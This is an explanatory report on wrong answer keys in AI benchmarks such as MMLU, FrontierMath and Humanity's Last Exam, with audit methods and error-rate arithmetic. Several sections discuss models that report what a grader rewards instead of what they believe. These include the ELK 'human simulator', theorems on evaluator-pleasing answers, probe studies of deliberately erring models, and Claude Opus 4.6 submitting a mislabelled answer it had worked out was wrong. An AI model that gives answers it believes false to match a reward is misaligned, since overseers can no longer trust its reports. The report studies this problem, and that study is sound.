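# How often factual labels are wrong in ways a stronger AI model could detect

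## What counts as a label error that a stronger model could detect

A factual label records a judgement about whether a statement is true or which of several answers to a question is correct. AI developers use these labels to test and train language models. To test a model, they ask it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and count how often its answers match the labels in the benchmark's answer key. To train a model, they adjust it so that answers matching the label become more likely. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts a question many times and software gives a numerical reward to the attempts that end in the labelled answer.

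The supervisor that supplies the labels may be a crowdworker paid by the item, a subject expert, a weaker AI model or a program that grades answers automatically, and all of them make mistakes. While models were less accurate than their supervisors, a wrong label was mostly noise. Once a model is more accurate than its supervisor on the questions at hand, it can correctly answer some that the supervisor got wrong.

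Anthropic ran into labels of this kind while training Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model's system card, a technical document published with the release, reproduces its reasoning on a geometry problem about the area S of a triangle. The working reaches −½S = −12, so S = 24, but the label was 48. The model derives 24, writes 48, corrects itself, writes that it keeps typing 48 by accident, and finally submits 48. Anthropic often saw this "answer thrashing" on problems with a wrong label. Its researchers also found that an internal feature promoting "48" was active while the model was still processing the question, which supports the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The case shows that such labels reach the training of a leading model, but not how common they are.

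### The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised this concern before models made it practical. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, they asked how to train a model to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer. Their running example is a vault that holds a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. A second component, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People watch the videos and answer the same questions, and their answers are the reporter's training labels.

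This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" answers from what the predictor has inferred about the vault, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach by watching the video. On videos that people judge correctly, the two give identical answers, so the labels favour neither. But suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake, and the person watching records that the diamond is still there. Training then penalises the direct translator for answering no and rewards the human simulator for answering yes. Every mistake that the simulator can reproduce makes training favour it more.

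In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues concluded that avoiding this advantage would in some sense require "zero systematic error" in the labels. They still treated data quality as a secondary problem, arguing that training might produce the human simulator even if every label were right, and that a method that favoured the honest reporter would tolerate some bad data. The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the method needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, the method can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They thought very careful labelling might achieve even one error in a billion. Supervisors could decline to judge whenever they were unsure, a second model could point out their possible mistakes, and developers could re-label the few examples with an outsized influence on the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier essay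 on the problem they cite, put far more weight on data quality.

Ordinary factual labels fall far short of these conditions. Supervisors label in bulk and often cannot abstain. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) audited a widely used multiple-choice benchmark and estimated that 6.49% of its questions were faulty. That is about 650 times the 1-in-10,000 mark, though a faulty question does not always have a wrong label.

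*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since turned the argument into theorems. It calls an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability of being true. A model is "robustly capable" if its behaviour stays optimal for its reward under any change of conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and a model can learn how those mistakes arise, then every robustly capable model will give the evaluator's answers in place of its own. A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Failure is then no longer guaranteed, but a training method that doesn't favour some robustly capable models over others may still produce the simulator.

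No existing model behaves optimally under every change of conditions, so for real systems the theorems indicate the direction of the effect but little about its size. Burns and colleagues trained real models on a weaker model's labels in their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. The condition that mistakes be learnable also matters a good deal. When supervisors share a popular misconception, their mistakes follow a pattern, and a model that learns it can earn reward on new questions by giving the popular answer. A clerk's slip, such as typing C where the source has B, follows no pattern, but a model can still memorize the one false answer, which may be all that happened with the triangle.

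### Error rate, detectable share and detectable rate

Suppose a supervisor has labelled 1,000 questions, and a thorough check finds that 100 of the labels are wrong. A stronger model, meaning one that is more accurate than the supervisor on these questions, answers 60 of the 100 correctly. It gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on 25 and no confident answer on the other 15.

| Labels | Number | Effect of rewarding the model for a match |
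|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | Rewards the truth, and corrects the model where it was mistaken |
| Wrong, and the model believes the correct answer | 60 | Rewards an answer that the model believes false |
| Wrong, and the model shares the mistake | 25 | Entrenches a false belief, though the model answers sincerely |
| Wrong, and the model is unsure | 15 | Pushes an undecided model towards a false answer |

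The error rate, e, is the share of all labels that are wrong: 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. A detectable label error is a wrong label on a question whose correct answer the stronger model believes with adequate confidence, and there are 60 of those. The detectable share, d, is the share of wrong labels that are detectable label errors, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The detectable rate, D, is their share of all labels, 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The three are tied together by a product:

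D = e × d = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

All 100 wrong labels do harm, but only the 60 that the model could detect have the effect that worried Christiano and colleagues. On those, training rewards the model for giving the supervisor's answer instead of its own correct one. The model and the supervisor are both wrong on the other 40, so training on them produces a mistaken model.

Keeping e and d separate is useful because they change for different reasons. More careful supervisors lower e, while a more knowledgeable model can raise d even if every label stays the same. Very different values of e and d can also produce the same D. If 30% of labels were wrong and the model could detect a fifth of them, D would again be 6%, but the model would miss 240 wrong labels in every thousand labels, compared with 40 in the example. A developer who cleaned the data by following up the model's objections could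 then fix only a fifth of the errors, rather than most of them.

The analyst has to choose what counts as "adequate confidence", and might require that the model give the correct answer a probability of at least 70%, or at least 95%. Raising this threshold moves questions out of the 60 and into the 15, which lowers d even though the labels and the model haven't changed. A figure for d therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

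### Wrong labels and other faulty questions

A model's answer can differ from the key for several reasons, and only some of them count toward e. Gema and colleagues checked items from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. For each item, their annotators checked in order whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option answered the question, and whether the key gave that option. They found items that failed at each step.

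Some questions are too unclear to have a correct answer. One econometrics item refers to "equation 16", which the question doesn't include. Many of the law questions depend on United States law but don't specify the jurisdiction. Without the missing context, the label can't be judged right or wrong, and a model that disagrees with it may only have assumed a different context. Labels are similarly hard to judge when good sources conflict. For an item about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, Gema and colleagues found one reputable source that supported the key and another that contradicted it. It is better for an auditor to exclude both kinds of item from the error count than to mark their labels right or wrong.

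Other questions have more than one right answer, for instance because two options are synonyms. In one formal logic item, the answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent. The label on the accepted answer is true, so a model that matches it answers correctly, but training penalises an equally good answer. If the dataset instead labelled each option true or false, the label on the rejected formula would be wrong and would count towards e.

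In the simplest case, a miskeyed item, the question is clear and exactly one option is correct, but the key lists another. The label is also wrong when no option is correct, which can happen when whoever prepared the test cut five options down to four and dropped the correct one. A model may well know the missing answer, but the multiple-choice format doesn't let it choose that answer.

Outdated answers are harder to classify. A label naming a country's prime minister may have been right when it was written and wrong a year later. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in existing benchmarks against the facts as of July 2025 and found between 24.19% and 63.78% of them outdated. The shares of whole benchmarks would be lower. Whether such a label counts as wrong depends on when one reads the question, so an auditor has to fix a date before counting. The distinction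 matters less for training, because if a model has learned the newer fact, rewarding the old one has the same effect as rewarding any other answer that contradicts what it has learned. The language models in the study mostly agreed better with current facts than with the answer keys, so the labels a stronger model flags in an old benchmark will probably include many outdated ones. These should be counted separately, because more careful supervisors would not have prevented them and the remedy is to update or date the question.

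### Knowing, guessing and reporting

It is harder to establish that a model knows the correct answer than that it gives the correct answer, because it may be guessing. In the example, the model is unsure about 15 of the wrong labels. Suppose each of those questions has four options and the model picks one at random. It will choose the correct answer on about four of them, so anyone who counted a single correct answer as a detection would find about 64 detectable errors instead of 60. The overcount grows with the number of questions on which the model guesses. Models tend to guess on hard questions, where supervisors are also most likely to make mistakes.

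Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty does not rule out lucky guesses either. It requires only that the model give the answer it considers most probable. A model that assigns 28% to one option and 24% to each of the other three is honest when it picks the first, even though it hardly knows the answer. The definition of a detectable label error therefore includes a minimum confidence level. Christiano and colleagues did not formally define knowledge, but their informal criteria require more than a correct output. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact and help the model do better at its task.

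Agreement with a wrong label is also weak evidence that the model shares the mistake. Gema and colleagues noticed in 2024 that language models scored at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones. A model that reasoned correctly should have disagreed with the wrong labels. The researchers suspected that the models had seen the questions and their labeled answers during training.

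A model can also represent the correct answer internally but output a different one. In 2023 Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, using only prompts without the name. The probes could also recover the correct answer on the "Bob" prompts, where the model's output was wrong. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on a different type of network. These models were small and were deliberately trained to make errors, but *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), drawing on several lines of earlier work, also concludes that relevant knowledge is often present in a model before its outputs express it reliably.

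In a more recent example, visible without a probe, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out in plain text that a triangle's area was 24, then submitted 48. The label, also 48, looks like a detectable error by the definition above, but a grader that compared only final answers with the key would have recorded a match.

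## Measuring wrong labels by expert re-annotation

To estimate the error rate, e, an auditor needs judgements more reliable than the original labels. The standard method is re-annotation, in which experts relabel a sample of questions and the auditor counts how many of the original labels were wrong. Gema and colleagues did this for MMLU and called the re-annotated sample MMLU-Redux. They published a count of each type of fault in each subject, so readers can follow the audit from the choice of questions to the final percentage.

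### Drawing the sample

MMLU has 1,534 test questions on professional law but only 100 on college chemistry. Gema and colleagues took 100 questions at random from each subject, so that even the smallest subjects got their own estimate. Fourteen experts checked the sampled questions. The first version of the resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, covered 30 subjects (3,000 questions), and the current one covers all 57 (5,700 questions).

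A sample of 100 questions is enough to reveal a very high error rate in a subject, but not to measure a low one precisely. In the law sample, the experts found two questions with the wrong option in the key. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 7%, or anywhere from 4 to more than 100 wrong keys in the full subject. Even if a sample of 100 had no wrong keys, the rate in a large subject could still be about 3%.

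The sample must also be random for its error rate to apply to the unchecked questions. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. For MALLS, they took the first 100 of 1,000 test items, reasoning that the order of the items was undocumented. If the items are ordered by difficulty or topic, the first 100 will differ from the other 900.

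Their results also show how much the error rate depends on what the label records. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of FOLIO items and 42% of MALLS items, far above the rates in the audits of factual questions described below. A formula can have many kinds of error, such as a misplaced quantifier or a missing condition. FOLIO also has simpler labels, which record whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and only 8.4% of those were wrong.

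### Hiding the old label

Experts who can see which answer the key marks as correct may persuade themselves to accept it, so it is safer to have them answer the question before they see the key. Gema and colleagues do not describe doing this. In their last check, the annotator decides whether the one valid option matches the key, so the annotator could presumably see the key throughout.

Their main safeguard was to trace questions to the original source wherever they could find it. This works well for copying errors. Most of the virology questions with wrong answer keys seem to come from a textbook's student resources, and some keys were wrong even on easy questions, such as one about the definition of a pandemic. The researchers suspect that MMLU's creators extracted the answers incorrectly. But tracing can't catch a mistake in the source itself. The faulty formal logic questions came mainly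 from a publisher's website, and MMLU's creators had copied them accurately.

Hiding the key creates a different difficulty, because when the expert and the key disagree, either may be wrong. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered 319 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, without seeing the key. Their answers matched it only between 50.7% and 58.8% of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard questions, 80% of which an early-2024 version of GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. They couldn't tell whether the mismatches came from the clinicians' mistakes, errors in the key, or differences between the standards followed by doctors trained in Britain and those assumed by an American exam, so these figures don't give an error rate for the key. Blind answers are useful for picking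 out questions for a second review, in which an expert weighs both answers against the sources.

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reports that Google researchers had US physicians relabel the entire MedQA test set of 1,273 questions when testing their Med-Gemini models. At least three physicians answered each question and also judged the answer in the key. Based on their responses, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% (about 37 questions) probably had a wrong label, and 0.7% were ambiguous. Since the physicians covered the whole test set, the remaining uncertainty comes from their judgement, not from sampling.

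In *Medmarks* (2026), physicians reviewed samples from MedQA and three other medical question sets and found questions about a photograph, an electrocardiogram or a patient summary that the dataset doesn't include. The review was qualitative, so it can't confirm the 3.8%.

### Separating wrong keys from unclear questions

The Med-Gemini figures suggest that fewer than half of the faulty questions in a benchmark have a wrong label. MMLU-Redux, whose annotators gave each question a single verdict, allows a finer breakdown. Its published counts for the first 30 subjects add up as follows.

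| Fault | Questions out of 3,000 | Is the label wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 85 | Impossible to judge |
| Unclear options | 24 | Impossible to judge |
| More than one correct option | 35 | No, but the key rejects another right answer |
| No correct option | 30 | Yes |
| Wrong option in the key | 84 | Yes |

Altogether, 258 questions (8.6%) are faulty, but only 114 (3.8% of the sample) have a label that is definitely wrong. If every unclear question also had a wrong label, the figure would be 7.4%, so the error rate in this sample is between 3.8% and 7.4%. Even leaving aside the unclear questions, 3.8% may be slightly too low, because a badly worded question with a wrong label would count only as badly worded.

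Virology and college chemistry account for 54 of the 84 wrong keys. In business ethics, 14 of the 100 sampled questions are faulty, but none has a wrong key. Many of the faulty questions originally listed several statements, and MMLU kept only the last one. The human aging questions have a similar problem. One is about advice in "this chapter's Senior View", which the reader can't see.

Virology is the subject that people quote most often, because 57% of its sampled questions are faulty, but not all of those questions have wrong labels. Gema and colleagues put the share of wrong keys at 30% in the text of their analysis, but at 33% in a figure caption and in the appendix. The appendix is more believable, because its row for virology adds up to exactly 100 questions, with 33 wrong keys. Another 4 questions have no correct option, which makes 37 wrong labels. Of the other 20 faulty questions,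 16 are unclear and 4 have several right answers.

Whether some labels count as wrong depends on a rule that the auditors have to set. For example, one professional accounting question has $242,000 marked as the correct answer, although the calculation gives $241,843. An auditor will pass that label only if they accept rounding. Writing such rules down before annotation starts helps keep annotators from making up different ones as they go.

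### Settling disagreements

Even with good rules, two experts will sometimes disagree about a label, and auditors report how often. The plain percentage can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 labels and each rejects 6, but there is no overlap between the two groups of 6. They agree on 88 labels, which sounds respectable, yet they haven't agreed on a single error. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Gema and colleagues use, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_c that two annotators would reach by chance if they accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as before:

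κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

In the example, each annotator accepts 94% of the labels and rejects 6%, so p_c = 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about −0.06. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so these two annotators agreed slightly less often than they would have by chance.

Kappa tends to be higher when errors are common. Brunello and colleagues' two reviewers disagreed about whether 9.1% of the FOLIO items were correct. With 42.5% of the labels wrong, the reviewers would agree on only about 51% of items by chance, so their observed agreement of 90.9% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.81. The true figure may be lower, because each reviewer checked a half that the other had already reviewed. They settled their remaining disagreements by discussion.

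Discussion takes time, so it is best saved for cases where it will help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) audited datasets for fact verification, the task of checking statements against documents. Two annotators read a model's reasoning about each statement and decided whether it was correct, and separately whether anything about the case was debatable. The researchers then revisited 106 cases in which the annotators disagreed about correctness but neither saw anything debatable, since one of them had probably just made a mistake. They moved the ambiguous cases into a separate dataset instead of forcing a verdict on them.

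High agreement still doesn't prove that the annotators are right, because both may overlook the same errors. One way to find out is to test them on labels whose status the auditor already knows. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did so in an audit of image labels. Its annotator never rejected a right label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If an annotator rejects right labels at rate a and accepts wrong labels at rate b, the auditor can recover the true error rate p from the observed rate p_obs:

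p = (p_obs − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0 and b = 0.29, the true error rate is the observed rate divided by 0.71. If the experts in MMLU-Redux had missed 29% of the wrong labels, the true error rate would be 5.4% rather than the 3.8% above. The 29% comes from image labels and doesn't carry over to exam questions, but a correction this large is a good reason to include such controls in any audit.

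### Why one audit gives both "more than 9%" and 6.49%

The last step is to turn the results for the sample into a rate for the whole benchmark. Gema and colleagues write that "more than 9%" of the examples are faulty, and they also estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are. The larger figure describes the audited questions, with every subject counting equally. It goes back to the first 30 subjects, where the published counts give 8.6%, a little less than the text claims. The smaller figure is an estimate for all 57 subjects, in which each subject's rate counts in proportion to the number of questions it has in MMLU:

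estimated rate = Σ (questions in the subject ÷ questions in MMLU) × (faulty share of the subject's sample)

Weighting the first 30 subjects by size raises their error rate from 9% to 10.0%. Virology has a very high error rate but counts for less because it is small, while professional law holds 21% of the questions in those subjects, and 18% of its sample was faulty. The lower rate of 6.49% for all of MMLU must therefore come from the 27 subjects that the researchers added later. If the earlier counts still stand, only about 3% of the questions in the added subjects can be faulty. Applying the weighted 30-subject rate to all of MMLU would overestimate its faults by about half.

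Estimating e requires counting only the labels that are definitely wrong. In the first 30 subjects, the weighted share of questions with a wrong key is 2.1%, and another 1.0% have no correct option, for a total of 3.1%. Faults of every kind affect 10.0%. Law is again the main reason for the gap, since 11 of its 100 sampled questions had more than one right answer. If wrong labels make up a similar proportion of the faults across all 57 subjects, e for MMLU is about 2%. This rough figure is a better starting point than 6.49% for estimating detectable label errors.

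### Reviewing only the labels that a model flags

If 2% of labels are wrong, experts who check labels at random will find about one error in every 50. To save effort, many researchers have a model pick out suspicious labels and review only those. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied this method to ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. For each set, they trained a classifier and compared its predictions with the labels to estimate how often one category had been mistaken for another. From this they estimated the number of errors and flagged that many of the most doubtful labels.

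Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged items. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the existing label. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. Confirmed errors made up between 0.15% (handwritten digits) and 10.12% (quick sketches) of the whole test set, with an average of 3.3%. Several of the sets concern matters of opinion, such as whether a film review is positive, so these numbers are weak evidence about factual labels. But the same method can also be used to check factual labels, and Northcutt and colleagues then tested what it misses.

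ImageNet is a set of photographs, each labelled with the object it shows. Experts reviewed 934 ImageNet images that a program had flagged and 1,000 that it had not.

| ImageNet images | Share of the test set | Experts found a label problem in | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.9% | 41.4% | 4.5 points |
| Not flagged | 89.1% | 16.0% | 14.3 points |

Images the program flagged were 2.6 times as likely to have a problem as unflagged ones, but there were so many more unflagged images that they held about three quarters of the problems. Northcutt and colleagues had put ImageNet's error rate at 6%, and after the expert review they revised it to nearly 20%. This rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Many photographs contain several objects, and in more than half of the problems in the unflagged images, the existing label was right but another would have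 been equally right. Without these cases, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9%.

The table is an instance of a general relation. If a model flags a share f of the labels, and a share p of the flagged labels and a share q of the unflagged ones are wrong, then

e = f × p + (1 − f) × q

A flagged-only review measures the first term but not the second. Since the second term can't be negative, the result is a lower bound on e if two conditions hold. First, the auditor must divide by the size of the whole set. Dividing by the number of flagged images would have put ImageNet's error rate at 54%. Second, the reviewers must rarely overturn a right label, which is less certain when they can see the model's suggestion. The crowdworkers saw it beside the existing label and preferred it for 24.7% of the flagged images that the experts also reviewed, while the experts preferred it for 17.7%.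 Often the experts had instead found that neither label was right. The existing label was still wrong in those cases, so the total number of errors hardly changed, but reviewers who defer to a model can also reject right labels.

To estimate the overall error rate, rather than only a lower bound on it, the auditor also has to check a random sample of the unflagged labels. A modest sample is often enough. If experts check 300 unflagged labels and find no errors, the error rate among unflagged labels is probably below 1%.

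Recent re-annotations often omit a random audit of the labels. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects the answer key of a benchmark about long documents, and its corrections come from questions where one AI system confidently disagreed with the key. The paper acknowledges that the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unmeasured without a random audit. It also leaves unchanged about 95 labels that a capable system disagreed with, because reviewers couldn't prove them wrong.

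*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a similar re-annotation of DeFacto, a dataset that records whether summaries are factually consistent with their source texts. A language model proposed possible errors, and the researchers reviewed them. They found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that had been labelled consistent (26%). This rate applies only to "consistent" labels, which a single overlooked detail can make wrong. The model may also have missed some errors.

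Flagging is an efficient way to clean a dataset. In a test on their logic data, Brunello and colleagues found that reviewers who started with the formulas a language model rejected could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy by checking fewer than 20% of the items. Without the flags, they would have had to check over 76%. A tenth of the items would still be wrong, and the flags alone are not enough to estimate how many errors remain.

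When language models flag the questions to inspect, the method has a further bias that matters for detectable label errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned questions from fifteen older test sets to build what they call platinum benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models of the time and inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. In the fourteen text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written, about twelve times the 26 whose labels they corrected. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected one label. One of the removed problems mentions ten cattle stalls at first and twenty later.

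The 26 corrections amount to 0.8% of the questions. Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound because they did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched the key. When the key is wrong on such a question, the models have either made the same mistake as the supervisor or memorised the key. This kind of review therefore finds mainly the wrong labels that models can detect, and its result is closer to the detectable rate, D, than to e. Using it as e would put the detectable share, d = D / e, close to 100% whatever its true value, because the count would omit the errors that the models share with the supervisor.

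## Errors in the answer keys of the hardest benchmarks

An expert can check most MMLU labels with a textbook or a short calculation, yet about 2% of them appear to be wrong. Leading models now score so well on such questions that researchers test them on much harder ones, some of which take a specialist days to answer. Few people can check those answers, and a proper check may take as long as solving the question. Auditors' estimates of the share of faulty questions in these harder benchmarks range from a few per cent to around half, partly because their methods differed.

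### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. A program compares the model's answer with the key, and the answers are complicated enough that a guess has less than a 1% chance of matching. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes and ambiguities. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors requiring correction in about 1 problem in 20. They called this rate comparable to that of ImageNet, whose estimated error rate had more than tripled after an expert review.

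Eighteen months later the figure was far higher. According to a notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but people still had to check them. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the number of problems it corrected or removed. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics.

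| Problems | Before the revision | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

"Error" may mean different things at each stage. In 2024 it meant anything that required correction, presumably in the question or the answer. The figure in the May notice covers only "fatal" errors, which the notice does not define. The 42% figure covers every problem that Epoch corrected or removed, so it may include milder faults.

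Epoch's figures also don't separate wrong answers from badly stated questions, so 42% is not an estimate of e. If wrong labels made up the same share of faults as in the first 30 subjects of MMLU-Redux (114 of 258), e would be about 19%, but research problems can have different faults from multiple-choice questions. Models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. Some models had therefore probably been giving correct answers that didn't match the old key. Clearer questions would raise scores too, so we can't tell from the increase how many answers in the old key were wrong.

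If the problems of 2024 were as faulty as those of 2026, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. A stronger reviewer could explain the difference. None of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested in 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the key was almost no evidence of an error. But the 2026 review also covered the whole set instead of a subsample, may have spent longer on each problem, and ended with people checking the results. Epoch had also added problems in the meantime. The June total is about 30 problems more than a third of the set. Either the AI system flagged more problems after 11 May, or people found errors that it had missed, or they also corrected errors that weren't fatal.

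Epoch could tell these explanations apart by asking mathematicians to review a random sample of the old problems without AI help, spending as long as the assisted review took. If they also found errors in about 40%, a more thorough review would be enough to explain the rise. It would be easier to count how many of the problems that passed the second review in 2024 needed correction in 2026. A high count would prove that the earlier reviewers had missed errors, but not whether they lacked the ability or the time.

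### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written by experts around the world. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, wanted questions that current models couldn't answer, so writers had to show that leading models failed a question before it could go to review. Reviewers then rated the question, but they didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind the answer if this would take more than five minutes.

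In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), it used its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent experts to check the 321 questions without images. They compared the answers and the question writers' rationales with published research. The research supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. The remaining 29% (± 3.7 points) conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature.

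A conflict with the literature is good evidence against a label, but some cases are clearer than others. One question asks how long an ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the key gives one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant pharmaceutical standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an ampoule immediately. Slides available online may have misled the question's writer, and FutureHouse noted that AI research tools often make the same mistake. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gives oganesson, of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published tables of the Earth's noble gases. In a third case, the auditors couldn't find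 a good source for the key's claim that adult snakeflies feed on nectar, which is weaker evidence against the label than a contradiction would be.

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the rule that models had to fail the questions. A writer can satisfy this rule with a truly difficult question, a trick question, or a question whose listed answer is wrong. FutureHouse thought the rule had encouraged so many "gotcha" questions that even the writers and reviewers became confused.

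The benchmark's authors replied in a revised version of their paper, available by September 2025. Another expert review they arranged, covering biology, chemistry and health questions, found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they flagged every question on which at least one expert dissented, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for combining verdicts. The authors added that other expert-level benchmarks have similar rates and that physicians often disagree about complex cases. That is a fair reason not to treat 18% as an error rate, but the disputed labels are no safer to train on as a result.

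Both audits covered only a few subjects, whereas *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered all 2,500 questions. In this project, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, and several AI models attempted each question repeatedly. The project's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For another 1,143, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and the project's experts settled on a final version. The other 689 remained uncertain.

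It would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of the labels were wrong. Many of the 1,143 repairs affected only the rationale, which plays no part in scoring. The models' scores make it possible to work out how many questions had a more serious fault. Zhai and colleagues report how much each model's accuracy rose on all the text-only questions, and how much it rose on those where they had changed the question or the answer. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the ratio of the two gains is the share of questions that they changed. For GPT-5.2,

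share changed = 9.95 points ÷ 38.04 points = 0.26

The estimate is 26% using the published scores of five of the seven models that have them, and 24% and 29% using the other two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the question or answer that the experts could repair. Most of the faulty answers were plainly wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted. The total faulty share would stay near 26% if none of the uncertain questions were faulty, but would be a little over half if all of them were.

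The uncertainty is concentrated in physics, engineering and the humanities, where the experts couldn't decide on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers that failed the first check, so an audit gives only a wide range for e. The undecided share is high partly because Zhai and colleagues left questions unresolved as a policy in fields where they thought nobody could check an answer objectively. In mathematics, the experts judged 37% of the answers that failed the first check wrong and left fewer than 4% undecided, and the results for biology and medicine are almost the same. If questions in mathematics, biology and medicine failed the first check as often as the rest of the benchmark, between 27% and 28% of all their answers were wrong, close to FutureHouse's figure.

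Some of the repairs are also open to dispute. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects. It asks what share of the draft the first model will accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because the hardware performs the two calculations differently and the results don't quite match. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original. Other corrections can't reasonably be disputed. The original answer to one geometry question was a formula that gave wrong results when the experts tried it on small cases.

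### GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers mostly use a subset of 198 called GPQA Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA's creators included a question in this subset only if two independent experts both answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it got it wrong. The first condition was demanding, since experts reached only 65% accuracy on the full set. A question with a wrong key could meet this condition only if both experts chose the same wrong option as the question's writer.

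The audits suggest that few of the Diamond answers are wrong. For *FindTheFlaws*, 20 validators, most of them with doctorates, checked a worked solution to each Diamond question. They disagreed with the question's writer on seven of the 198 questions (3.5%). For several of these, one of GPQA's original validators had already expressed doubt. The true number of errors could be higher, because the solutions were based on the writer's explanation and the validators may have accepted a persuasive mistake.

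*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a similar number by looking only at models' answers. Item response theory is a statistical method that relates a respondent's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly. On six of the 165 Diamond questions analyzed (3.6%), weaker models answered almost at random while stronger models converged on an option that the key marks wrong. A wrong key could produce this pattern, but so could a wrong option that misleads stronger models, and GPQA's writers had designed the wrong options to be plausible. The researchers lacked the expertise to tell which explanation was right and treated the key as correct.

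A third audit, *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), makes the much larger claim that at least 26% of GPQA Diamond questions are defective, counting questions with missing information as well as factual mistakes. An independent researcher conducted the audit using an AI tool and calculation scripts. The report's lower bound for Humanity's Last Exam is inconsistent, given as 47% in one place and 58% in another.

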